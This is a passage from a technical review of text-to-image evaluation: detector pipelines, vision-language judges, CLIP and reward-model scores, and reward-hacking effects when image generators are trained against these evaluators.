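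A language model chose combinations of objects and properties in which the negated property could plausibly have appeared. A prompt such as "a cup that is not flying" would be a poor test, because a generator that ignored "not" would still pass. Fixed templates turned the combinations into prompts, so the positive and negated versions differ only in the negation. Every object must still appear in the image, even for a prompt such as "a non-wooden bench".

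The evaluator is a chain of specialized models. RF-DETR-XL detects the objects, SAM 2 refines their outlines, and Depth-Anything V2 estimates which is closer to the viewer. For colour and material, SigLIP 2, a newer pair of text and image encoders of the CLIP type, compares a cut-out of the object with each option. If s(v) is its score for colour v and s(max) is the highest score for any colour, the object counts as having colour v when

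s(v) ≥ s(max) − 0.5

A positive statement passes if the stated relation holds, and a negated one passes if it doesn't. The program uses fixed rules to decide relations. For example, one object is "bigger than" another if its outline covers at least 5% more area. When a direction, size or depth is too close to decide, the program assigns no relation, so a positive statement fails and a negated one passes.

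### Agreement on 600 labelled images

Thirty-six people labelled 600 of the generated images, with three people answering a question about each object and statement. An image counted as correct only if the majority answer was right for every object and statement, and 34.3% of images met this standard.

Elfatairy and colleagues questioned eight vision-language judges in three ways. The first used one question about the whole prompt. The second used a separate question about each element, phrased positively ("is the bench wooden?"). The third used the same separate questions but phrased the negated statements negatively ("is the bench non-wooden?"). The table gives kappa for each.

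| Evaluator | Whole prompt | Separate questions | Separate questions, negative form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.482 | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.482 | 0.697 | 0.541 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.484 | 0.695 | 0.526 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.353 | 0.690 | 0.502 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.252 | 0.597 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.352 | 0.528 | 0.443 |
| VQAScore | 0.336 | 0.499 | 0.486 |
| mPLUG | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.101 |

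The detector pipeline reached 0.720. Only Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher, and only with separate positive questions. The pipeline's score may be slightly too high, because its thresholds were fitted to 140 of the same 600 images. Single annotators reached 0.656, but each was compared with two others, a less reliable standard than the majority of three.

Of the 394 images that people rejected, the pipeline accepted 46, or 12%. With separate positive questions, Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 8% and VQAScore 16%. These miss rates were measured on the generators' own errors, so they need no correction for error correlation.

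Every judge agreed less with people when the questions were in negative form, with agreement falling by 0.013 to 0.188. Larger size did little to prevent this, since agreement fell by 0.169 for InternVL3.5-38B. If the answer to "is the bench wooden?" is yes, the answer to "is the bench non-wooden?" should be no, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer for only 40.7% of the negated statements and Qwen3-VL-32B for 77.5%. A developer who asks a judge whether an image fits the prompt "a non-wooden bench" may therefore get the same kind of error from the judge as from the generator, even if the two share no encoder. Rewriting the question in positive form avoids much of this error.

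Negated statements are harder for people too. On single statements, agreement between annotators was 0.733 for positive ones and 0.597 for negated ones.

### Similarity and reward scores on the same images

CLIPScore and the reward models give scores rather than verdicts, so Elfatairy and colleagues compared their rankings of the images with people's rankings using Kendall's tau. This is roughly the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. PickScore reached 0.277, HPSv2 0.223, ImageReward 0.186 and CLIPScore 0.131. NegationCLIP, used here as an evaluator, reached only 0.166. Every judge except mPLUG reached at least 0.388 when asked about the whole prompt.

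For prompts with one positive statement, the six similarity and reward scores had a tau with human labels between 0.205 and 0.491. For prompts with one negated statement, the range was −0.222 to 0.207, and PickScore fell from 0.491 to −0.019. Each figure is based on 90 images and has a margin of error of about ±0.16, so most of the negation results can't be distinguished from zero. The scores seem not to register negation, but there is little evidence that they are higher for images containing what the prompt excludes.

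This comparison somewhat disadvantages reward models because it ranks images from different prompts together, and preference training doesn't make a reward model's scores comparable across prompts. PickScore might do better in best-of-n selection, which compares images for a single prompt. But differences in scale between prompts should also hurt the ranking for positive prompts, and PickScore did fairly well on those.

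### What detector pipelines share with generators

GenEval and NegT2IBench avoid CLIP-type encoders when checking number and position but use them elsewhere, so the separation between generator and evaluator is only partial. GenEval's colour checks use CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder is also in Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. In NegT2IBench, SigLIP 2 accounts for 1.14 billion of the pipeline's 1.24 billion parameters.

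The overlap is probably not very harmful, because the encoder's task is narrow. It classifies one object on a grey background by colour, from ten options, or by material, from four, and the program handles the "non-" in the prompt. CLIP-type models recognize colour well, as the recoloured photographs in the What'sUp test showed. On material, NegT2IBench's pipeline matched the human ranking better than any of the eight judges, with a tau of 0.785. A fault could still go unnoticed if the encoder confused two materials and the generator had learned the same confusion.

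### How often current generators fail

Elfatairy and colleagues used this evaluator to score 211,200 images from eleven generator set-ups. The table gives the share of images that met every requirement. The NegationCLIP row gives the results for the encoder swap that made almost no difference.

| Generator | One positive statement | One negated statement | Two of each | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
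| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 6.2% | 31.4% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 6.4% | 31.3% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 8.4% | 30.3% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 4.8% | 26.6% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 3.8% | 24.6% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 4.9% | 24.6% |
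| HiDream-I1 | 54.8% | 43.9% | 4.1% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP | 35.7% | 44.3% | 0.5% | 14.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 0.5% | 14.5% |

The pipeline accepted slightly more of the labelled images than people did (36.8% against 34.3%), so an overly strict evaluator can't explain the low scores.

Colour had the largest gap between single positive statements (85.0%) and negated ones (31.3%). A generator that ignored "non-red" and gave the cup one of the ten colours at random would avoid red 90% of the time. The low score for negated statements therefore suggests that naming a colour makes the generator more likely to use it, even after "non-". For 41.5% of the failed statements across all categories, the image showed what the prompt had ruled out.

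The results for depth are less reliable. Negated statements did slightly better than positive ones, but 55.5% of the negated statements that passed did so only because the program couldn't tell which object was in front.

Generators also fail on prompts without negation. GenEval 2's prompts combine three to ten requirements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". When people judged the images, the best score was 35.8%, from Qwen-Image after a language model had expanded the prompts. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time.

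For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) chose 801 prompts to be as hard as possible, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator they tested, met every requirement in 23.9% of them, and GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, reached 40.5%. On prompts about quantity and precision, the three scored 17.1%, 13.2% and 40.8%, respectively.

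### Judges tested on damaged images

Human labels on ordinary output show how often a judge is wrong overall. To find out which errors the judge misses, researchers can add a known error to a good image. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a test called Focus. Gemini-3-Pro-Image made images for 750 prompts and then edited them to introduce errors, such as putting a cup under a table when the prompt called for it to be on top. People checked the edits and set aside those that did not contradict the prompt.

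Four judges, Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, first scored the images one at a time with a simple instruction. The damaged image got the same score as the original in 46% to 55% of cases. Scoring several named aspects separately reduced this to between 33% and 47%. When the judges compared the two images side by side, aspect by aspect, they failed to choose the original in 18% to 26% of cases. Violations of physical plausibility, such as a shadow pointing towards the light, were the hardest to detect.

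With the simple instruction, Gemini-3.1-Pro's score changed for 54% of the damaged images but also for 45% of the harmlessly edited ones, so much of the apparent detection may be noise. In the aspect-by-aspect comparison, it preferred one image in at least 85% of the harmless pairs. Some of its success with damaged images may therefore come from detecting traces of editing. Gemini-3.1-Pro usually performed best in these tests, but it also wrote the instructions for the edits, which may have favoured errors it could detect.

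### Typical images that are wrong

An evaluator can also prefer a wrong image because it looks more typical. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) pairs correct images of unusual subjects with incorrect images of typical ones. If the prompt asks for an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks, the correct image might show a penguin and two stalks, and the incorrect one a robin and three. The errors are in number, colour, size or layout, and the pairs cover animals, objects and people.

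On 1,000 pairs, CLIPScore preferred the wrong image 71.6% of the time and PickScore 70.2%. VQAScore and GPT-4o each did so in more than 45% of pairs, and GPT-5 in 24.1%. People who labelled a smaller set always preferred the correct image.

A failure rate of 70% is worse than guessing, so CLIPScore and PickScore favoured the error in these pairs. They could have done so without misreading "two". A CLIP-type evaluator that ignored the number of stalks but scored a robin as a better match for "animal" would choose the robin every time. To separate misreading from a preference for typical images, Roy and colleagues would have needed pairs in which the typical image was correct, where an evaluator that scored only typicality would do very well.

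Whatever the reason, best-of-n selection picks the typical but wrong image. Generators probably tend to produce typical images too, since they are trained on similar web data. A generator and an evaluator could therefore both make this error without sharing an encoder.

### Recent judges that agree closely with people

Vision-language judges have improved. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) found that the judge-based metrics of the time did not significantly outperform CLIPScore on a hard set of actual generator errors. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro ranks generators in nearly the same order as people do when it judges, yes or no, whether each image meets each of a list of specific requirements. Ten strong generators, not including the top-ranked GPT-4o-1.5, averaged 96.2% on world knowledge, 81.8% on grammar (which includes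 negation) and 74.4% on logical reasoning.

Automatic evaluators can match human rankings of generators more easily than human labels on individual images. For example, an evaluator that misses half of the counting errors in every generator's output will still rank the generators correctly.

GenOlympiad provides stronger evidence because Hu and colleagues compared answers to individual questions. Forty-one people answered 365 questions about generated images, and the automatic evaluator agreed with the majority on 95.3% of all the questions and 95.7% of the hard ones.

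Much of this is due to the evaluator's procedure. For a question about number, it draws a box around each object, has Gemini 2.5 Flash check every box, redraws the wrong ones, and uses a program to do the counting. On 117 hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time with this procedure. The procedure takes about 60 calls to the judge per image, and it gives no score when it can't locate the objects reliably.

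Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.6 or GPT-4.1 made little difference, and any two of the three agreed on more than 96% of the questions. Two judges that each independently differed from people on 4.7% of yes-or-no questions would differ from each other on about 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 differed on only 3.3%, so if they were about equally accurate, most of their disagreements with people were on the same questions. People may have been wrong on some of those, and the scoring program that all three judges share may account for others.

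### What an average can hide

Suppose that a share w of the test questions depends on one skill, and that an evaluator agrees with people on a share A₂ of those and A₁ of the rest. Its overall agreement is

A = (1 − w) A₁ + w A₂

so a small w makes even complete blindness to the skill hard to see. Among the elements that people labelled for NegT2IBench, about 19% were negated statements. Asked about those in negative form, InternVL3-8B was right 54.7% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.085. It was right on 90.9% of the other elements, so its overall accuracy was still 84%.

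Reporting each skill separately helps only if the labelled images contain enough errors. When a language model expanded GenEval's prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's images. That leaves about 18 wrong images across six tasks, an average of three per task, far too few to distinguish an evaluator that detects counting errors from one that never does.

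## What happens when generators are optimized against these evaluators

Training a generator on an evaluator's score usually raises that score, whether or not the images improve. Checking whether they improve requires a measure that was not used in training. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) made this check for several kinds of reward in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*.

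Hong and colleagues used Janus-Pro, a language model that both interprets and generates images. It processes the prompt itself and does not use CLIP's text encoder. They trained copies of it for about 3,000 steps on four rewards: HPSv2; Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to classify whether an image fits its prompt; and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO.

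Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score and the rating from an aesthetics predictor, but lowered the scores for composition and for agreement with the prompt. The images became garish, and the scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM had roughly the opposite effect. The generator produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and the aesthetic scores fell.

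PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, including HPSv2. Both models started from the same OpenCLIP weights, so PickScore would probably have risen too if the generator had been exploiting a weakness in those weights. The generator seems instead to have exploited something HPSv2 acquired in fine-tuning, such as a tendency to score vivid colour highly.

### Artifacts under every reward

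Under all four rewards, the generator also drew physically impossible things, such as misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether evaluators detect such artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with one that had artifacts for the same prompt. The table shows how often each evaluator gave the higher score to each kind of image.

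| Evaluator | Clean image | Tie | Image with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

HPSv2 did little better than chance. Grounding DINO and ORM scored most pairs as ties, presumably because a bent racket is still recognizable as a racket, but when their scores differed, the image without artifacts usually scored higher. The aesthetics predictor and MANIQA gave the image with artifacts the higher score more often than chance would easily explain, so training a generator on either could make artifacts more common.

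Many evaluators miss these artifacts, but a shared encoder cannot be the reason. A detector and a CLIP-based reward model both miss them, and Janus-Pro doesn't use CLIP to encode its prompts. A simpler explanation is that nobody trained these evaluators to detect artifacts. Hong and colleagues' runs therefore show ordinary reward hacking.

It is less clear how much harm the training did. Hong and colleagues also tested the generators, Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on WISE, a set of prompts that require world knowledge. GPT-4o was the judge, and scores run from 0 to 1.

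| Reward | 1B, fits prompt | 1B, realism | 7B, fits prompt | 7B, realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |

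Every reward improved the smaller generator on both measures, despite the artifacts. The larger generator trained on HPSv2 is the clearest case of reward hacking, since it got worse on both measures while its attractiveness score rose from 0.553 to 0.653. A weak generator apparently has more to gain from an imperfect reward than a strong generator does.

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

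R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure reworded the question using about 200 labelled images, without retraining the model. In each round it examined images that the model misjudged with the current wording, proposed new wordings, and kept those that best separated clean images from faulty ones. The resulting score ranked the clean image above the faulty one in 161 of the 202 pairs.

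Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 made the larger generator's images much more realistic, but they still matched their prompts slightly less well than before any training. Penalizing artifacts does not teach a generator to count or place objects, so each kind of blind spot seems to need its own fix.

### A CLIP reward that improved counting

Training on a CLIP score can improve a generator's counting, even if CLIP itself counts poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) used their method, Mask-GRPO, to train the generator Show-o with CLIP as the reward. Show-o's accuracy on GenEval's counting prompts rose from 49% to 69%, its accuracy on position prompts from 11% to 35%, and its overall score from 0.53 to 0.73. The training prompts came from LAION and included none in GenEval's style.

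GenEval counts objects with a detector, so CLIP's scoring errors could not have produced the gain in counting. FID on ordinary captions also improved slightly, from 9.24 to 8.32. These results show no sign of reward hacking, but they don't test the effect of a shared encoder, because Show-o processes prompts with a language model rather than CLIP's text encoder.

Luo and colleagues attribute the success to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares images for the same prompt. The generator makes a group of images, and image j gets the advantage

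Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the CLIP score. Training makes images with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The reward therefore doesn't need to be accurate in absolute terms. It only needs to give correct images higher scores than incorrect ones within the group, which Luo and colleagues call "relative correctness".

A weak tendency of this kind is enough. If a share p of the images are correct, and the correlation between score and correctness within the group is r, the average advantage of correct images exceeds that of incorrect ones by

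r / √(p(1 − p))

For counting, where about half of Show-o's images were correct at the start, this lead is about 2r. With r = 0.1, correct images would lead by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, which is too small for reliable grading but could add up over thousands of groups. With r = 0 there is no lead, comparing images within a group cannot create one, and dividing by the standard deviation only amplifies noise.

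To show that CLIP captures relative correctness, Luo and colleagues generated ten images with the correct number of objects, such as four vases, and used CLIP to score each against prompts giving the right number, half of it and twice it. The right number scored highest all ten times. Random guessing would produce this result less than once in 50,000 attempts. A general preference for one number cannot explain it either, because CLIP scored "two" above "four" for two backpacks and the reverse for four vases.

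But the check used only ten images, and the contrasts were easy. CLIP had to tell four vases from two or eight, while generators are typically off by one. The check also compared different prompts for the same image, whereas GRPO compares different images for the same prompt. A test closer to GRPO would have scored images of three, four and five vases against the prompt "four vases".

Luo and colleagues also discarded groups of images with unusually similar CLIP scores and generated new ones, which may have helped with CLIP's weaknesses. Without this filter, the overall GenEval score reached only 0.60. The filter probably removes many groups in which CLIP fails to distinguish right images from wrong ones, although steadier training may account for some of its benefit.

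### Which skills improve

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, also found that a CLIP reward improves GenEval results. They distilled a slower generator, MaskGen-L, into one that makes an image in a single step, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four rewards. Unlike Luo and colleagues, they sent the reward's gradient back into the generator. The FID column (lower is better) uses MJHQ as its reference collection.

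| Reward | GenEval | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 42.4% | 0.299 | 27.14 | 9.73 |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 0.332 | 27.44 | 9.59 |
| ImageReward | 45.0% | 0.276 | 31.18 | 21.80 |
| PickScore | 43.2% | 0.302 | 28.83 | 22.36 |
| HPS | 43.3% | 0.287 | 33.89 | 34.59 |

Training on HPS raised the HPS score by a quarter but more than tripled FID, while GenEval barely changed. The images were oversaturated, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment, so this too is ordinary reward hacking. CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, was the only reward that clearly improved correctness, and it did not worsen FID. Training an evaluator to predict what people like seems to have made it a worse measure of whether an image matches the prompt.

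The next table separates GenEval results by skill, because an overall score doesn't show whether a generator improved at the skills CLIP judges badly. It covers several generators trained on evaluators that use CLIP or BLIP. The results for Show-o come from Luo and colleagues, and those for MaskGen-L and Meissonic, another one-step generator, come from Zhu and colleagues. The results for SANA-Sprint come from *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026), and those for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium come from *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

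| Generator | Reward | Two objects | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | CLIP | 52% → 90% | 49% → 69% | 11% → 35% |
| MaskGen-L, one step | CLIP and ImageReward | 39% → 59% | 35% → 41% | 7% → 9% |
| Meissonic, one step | CLIP and ImageReward | 53% → 75% | 22% → 39% | 7% → 10% |
| SANA-Sprint | CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore | 68% → 74% | 60% → 66% | 40% → 41% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 79% → 94% | 59% → 77% | 28% → 31% |
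| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | ImageReward | 79% → 92% | 59% → 52% | 28% → 70% |

The generators got better at drawing both requested objects in all six cases, and better at counting in all but one. Position scores rose by three points or less in four of the six. This fits the tests on photographs, in which CLIP could roughly judge quantity but was close to chance on position.

Even those small gains in position accuracy may only reflect more images containing both objects. Two objects can't be in the right arrangement if one is missing. Meissonic's position accuracy rose from 7% to 10%, but it was 13% of two-object accuracy both before and after training, so the rise is about what one would expect from fewer missing objects alone. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, the ratio went from 35% to 33%. The ratio is only a rough guide, because GenEval tests the two skills on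 different prompts.

For Show-o the ratio rose from 21% to 39%, so missing objects explain only part of its gain. Show-o may also have learned to draw the objects further apart. GenEval tends to reject overlapping objects, and two clearly separate objects placed at random would satisfy a requested direction between a quarter and half of the time, depending on how one counts diagonal placements. Show-o could therefore have reached 35% without learning what "left of" means. Prompting it with both "a cup left of a plate" and "a plate left of a cup" would show whether its images change with the word order.

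Selecting and adjusting images during generation gave a similar pattern. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues ran their trained MaskGen-L generator from four starting points, used the rewards' gradients to adjust its input four times, and kept the image with the best combined score from CLIP, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore. The counting score rose from 41% to 68%, and the position score from 9% to 14%. Using all four evaluators improved position barely more than using one, probably because none of the four measures it well.

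These results are the closest that optimization experiments come to showing a shared blind spot. The generators made fewer of the errors that the rewards can detect but kept making one that the rewards can hardly detect. The results do not show that a shared encoder caused the generators' errors in the first place.

ImageReward was near chance at judging position in photographs, yet training on it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's position accuracy from 28% to 70%. The reason is unclear. Zhou and colleagues trained on 100,000 prompts about spatial relations. Even a very weak signal might be enough over a long run on such prompts, although training on PickScore with the same prompts and settings produced almost no improvement. ImageReward may judge position better in generated images than in photographs. A near-chance result on photographs therefore doesn't reliably predict what a generator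 will learn from an evaluator.

### When a CLIP reward makes a generator worse

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, had a much worse result with CLIP. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on a CLIP score and labeled the run a "crash" in their results table. The average aesthetic rating fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and JPEG file size, a crude measure of image detail, fell from 313 to 280.

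Ba and colleagues argue that CLIP penalizes detail that the prompt doesn't mention. They write the CLIP score of image v and text t as approximately

I(v; t) / √( I(t) × [ I(v; t) + I(v | t) ] )

where I(v; t) is the information that the image and text have in common, I(t) is the information in the text, and I(v | t) is whatever else the image contains. Suppose an image shows everything in the prompt, so that I(v; t) and I(t) are both 1. With no extra detail the score is 1. With three units of extra detail it is 1/√4, or 0.5, although the image is just as faithful to the prompt. This is an analogy more than a derivation, since CLIP's vectors all get scaled to the same length and don't measure amounts of information.

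Ba and colleagues' argument helps reconcile the experiments. They expect a CLIP reward to help generators that often miss what the prompt asks for, and to harm those that already follow it well, because the easiest way left to raise the score is to remove detail. Show-o and MaskGen-L had overall GenEval scores of 0.53 and 0.42 before training, and both improved. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the slower model that the Turbo version is based on, scores 0.71 in Luo and colleagues' list.

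Training with the reward's gradient is another possible cause. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that access to this gradient can make it easier for a generator to exploit the reward. Ba and colleagues used the gradient, while Luo and colleagues did not. But Zhu and colleagues also used it, and their CLIP-trained generator did not collapse, so the gradient alone cannot explain the collapse.

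Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses two CLIP text encoders, so it has the most obvious overlap with its reward of the generators trained on CLIP alone in these experiments. The overlap probably did not cause the collapse, which is best described as ordinary reward hacking. Ba and colleagues' explanation depends only on how CLIP scores images, and would apply equally to a generator that used T5. Their two checks measure detail and attractiveness, so they could not have revealed a shared error about number or position.

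### How separate the checks are

*A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2025) reviews such comparisons and concludes that a gain on an optimized score needs confirmation outside "that scoring path". A second evaluator with a different name may not provide that confirmation.

The experiments by Kim and colleagues show why. Their method, LeNO (Learning Noise Optimization), leaves the generator as it is and trains a small add-on to adjust the random noise z from which the generator starts. The add-on proposes a correction a, and the generator then starts from

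z′ = |z| × (z + a) / |z + a|

which changes the direction of the noise but not its length. Kim and colleagues trained separate add-ons for SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, on three rewards and scored the images from each with all three. The table shows the change in each score compared with SDXL-Turbo alone.

| Trained on | Aesthetics predictor | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics predictor | +0.062 | +0.112 | +0.059 |
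| PickScore | +0.051 | +0.470 | +0.160 |
| ImageReward | +0.038 | +0.048 | +0.227 |

No score fell on average, and Kim and colleagues conclude that their method does not exploit quirks of a single reward model. That seems fair for the images' appearance, because scores on MUSIQ, an image-quality measure that doesn't use CLIP, also rose for all three add-ons, and the images for a given prompt remained about as varied as before.

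But the three rewards are not very independent. The aesthetics predictor and PickScore both use versions of CLIP. ImageReward is built on BLIP, but it was trained on human preferences, as PickScore was. Making an image more attractive but no more correct could raise all three scores. PickScore and ImageReward are also both near chance at judging position in photographs, and the aesthetics predictor does not use the prompt. If an add-on had made SDXL-Turbo worse at placing objects, this table would probably not have shown it.

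Kim and colleagues' own results on GenEval are a better check on correctness. With the separate add-on for SANA-Sprint, which they trained on four rewards together, the overall score rose from 0.67 to 0.70. The position score went from 40% to 41%, a slight gain with no sign of harm.

LeNO also has less opportunity for reward hacking than the other methods. The generator's weights don't change, and a penalty during training keeps the corrections small, so the images remain ones that SDXL-Turbo could have produced by chance. This makes LeNO closer to best-of-n selection than to retraining, so its good results don't imply that longer or less restricted training on the same rewards would be safe.

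The evaluation of Ba and colleagues' remedy has a similar problem. They trained a new reward, called HP, by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder to give highly detailed images higher scores. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on HP raised the aesthetic rating from 6.29 to 6.45, but the predictor that produces this rating also uses CLIP image features. JPEG file size, which is measured without CLIP, rose from 313 to 335. This is better evidence that the images gained detail, though not that people would prefer them.

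### Rewards that can judge position

If a blind spot in the reward holds a generator back, a reward without that blind spot should lead to better images. Su and colleagues trained a reward model partly on examples that pair one image with a correct prompt and an incorrect one. As in their caption tests, the image's attractiveness can't help the model choose, because the image is the same for both prompts. The model raised GenEval results by 4.0% on average when used to select images and by 5.5% when used to train generators. GenEval doesn't use a judge like their reward model to score number and position.

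Zhou and colleagues went further by calculating the reward from measurements. In their system, SpatialReward, a fine-tuned language model first turns the prompt into a list of requirements, such as two cups, one plate, and the plate to the left. Detectors then locate the objects in the image. For a requested number N* and a detected number N, the reward for counting is

exp(−|N − N*|)

so for "five apples" an image with five gets 1, one with four gets 0.37, and one with three gets 0.14. A CLIP score may hardly distinguish those images. For spatial relations, Qwen2.5-VL gets the coordinates of the detected objects and works out step by step whether the relation holds. The system also subtracts points if the image shows something that the prompt rules out.

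Each reward in the next table was used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same prompts and settings. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned to score images.

| Reward | Two objects | Counting | Position | GenEval overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79% | 59% | 28% | 67% |
| PickScore | 94% | 77% | 31% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 58% | 48% | 24% | 61% |
| ImageReward | 92% | 52% | 70% | 80% |
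| UnifiedReward | 98% | 90% | 81% | 89% |
| SpatialReward | 99% | 86% | 98% | 95% |

The rise in the position score from 28% to 98% suggests that the text encoders had not been limiting this generator. Training of this kind normally changes only the denoising network. If the two CLIP encoders and T5 stayed the same, their vectors for "a cup left of a plate" must already have differed enough from those for the reverse arrangement, but the denoising network had not learned to use the difference. That difference may well have come from T5, so the result may not hold for generators that have only CLIP.

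This makes PickScore's failure to improve position look like a fault in the evaluator alone. The generator could learn position, but PickScore barely rewarded it for doing so.

However, an evaluator that judges images accurately can still be a poor reward. Qwen2.5-VL picked the right caption for 97% of the What'sUp photographs in Su and colleagues' test, but training on its score alone made the generator worse at all three skills. The test used the model's probability of answering "Yes", and a model that is accurate in that format may still give noisy or exploitable scores in another. When Zhou and colleagues removed the detectors from SpatialReward, the overall GenEval score dropped from 95% to 70%, close to where the generator had started.

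The 98% for position probably overstates accuracy somewhat, because SpatialReward and GenEval both locate objects with detectors and identify colours by giving CLIP a cut-out of the object. A generator trained on SpatialReward may learn to draw objects that are large, separate and easy to detect, which would raise its GenEval score even if people saw less improvement. On the more complex spatial relations in SpatRelBench, Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark, accuracy rose only from 22% to 43%. They also report gains for FLUX.1, but these are hard to interpret because they put its starting position accuracy at 67%, while Kim and colleagues list 21%.

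Zhou and colleagues tested SpatialReward on 500 images that people had labelled as spatially right or wrong. It agreed with the labels 79% of the time, compared with 70% for ImageReward and 68% for CLIPScore. But those images came from GPT-4o, not the generator being trained. Human labels on that generator's images from before and after training would show how much of the gain is real and reveal any errors it had learned to make that the detectors miss.

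## Reward models that share pretraining with the generator or with each other

A reward model and a generator can share much more than a text encoder. Language model developers often start a model and its reward model from the same pretrained network, and some researchers now do this for images and video.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5 as its own reward model

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a reward model, then used it to train another copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Their reward model, also called DiT-Reward, first converts an image into the compressed form z that the generator works on. It then adds a trace of random noise ε, because the denoising network learned from noisy images:

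z′ = 0.995z + 0.005ε

The denoising network processes z′ together with the prompt, much as it would at the end of generating an image. DiT-Reward takes the vectors for all image positions at four of the network's 38 layers and averages them within each layer. A small added network turns the four averages into one score. Yang and colleagues trained the model to score the preferred image in each pair higher, using the same mixture of human preference data as HPSv3.

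This training changed the denoising network but not the three text encoders. The generator and the reward model therefore use identical text encoders, and their denoising networks started from the same weights. This overlap lets DiT-Reward score the generator's compressed images without decoding them into pixels. Scoring takes 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3.

DiT-Reward predicted human preferences better than HPSv3 on all four test sets, by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then trained one copy of the generator on each reward, using the same prompts and settings, with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for this type of generator. Every 60 training steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the overall ratings, which are averaged over 18 checkpoints for the two trained generators.

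| Generator | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

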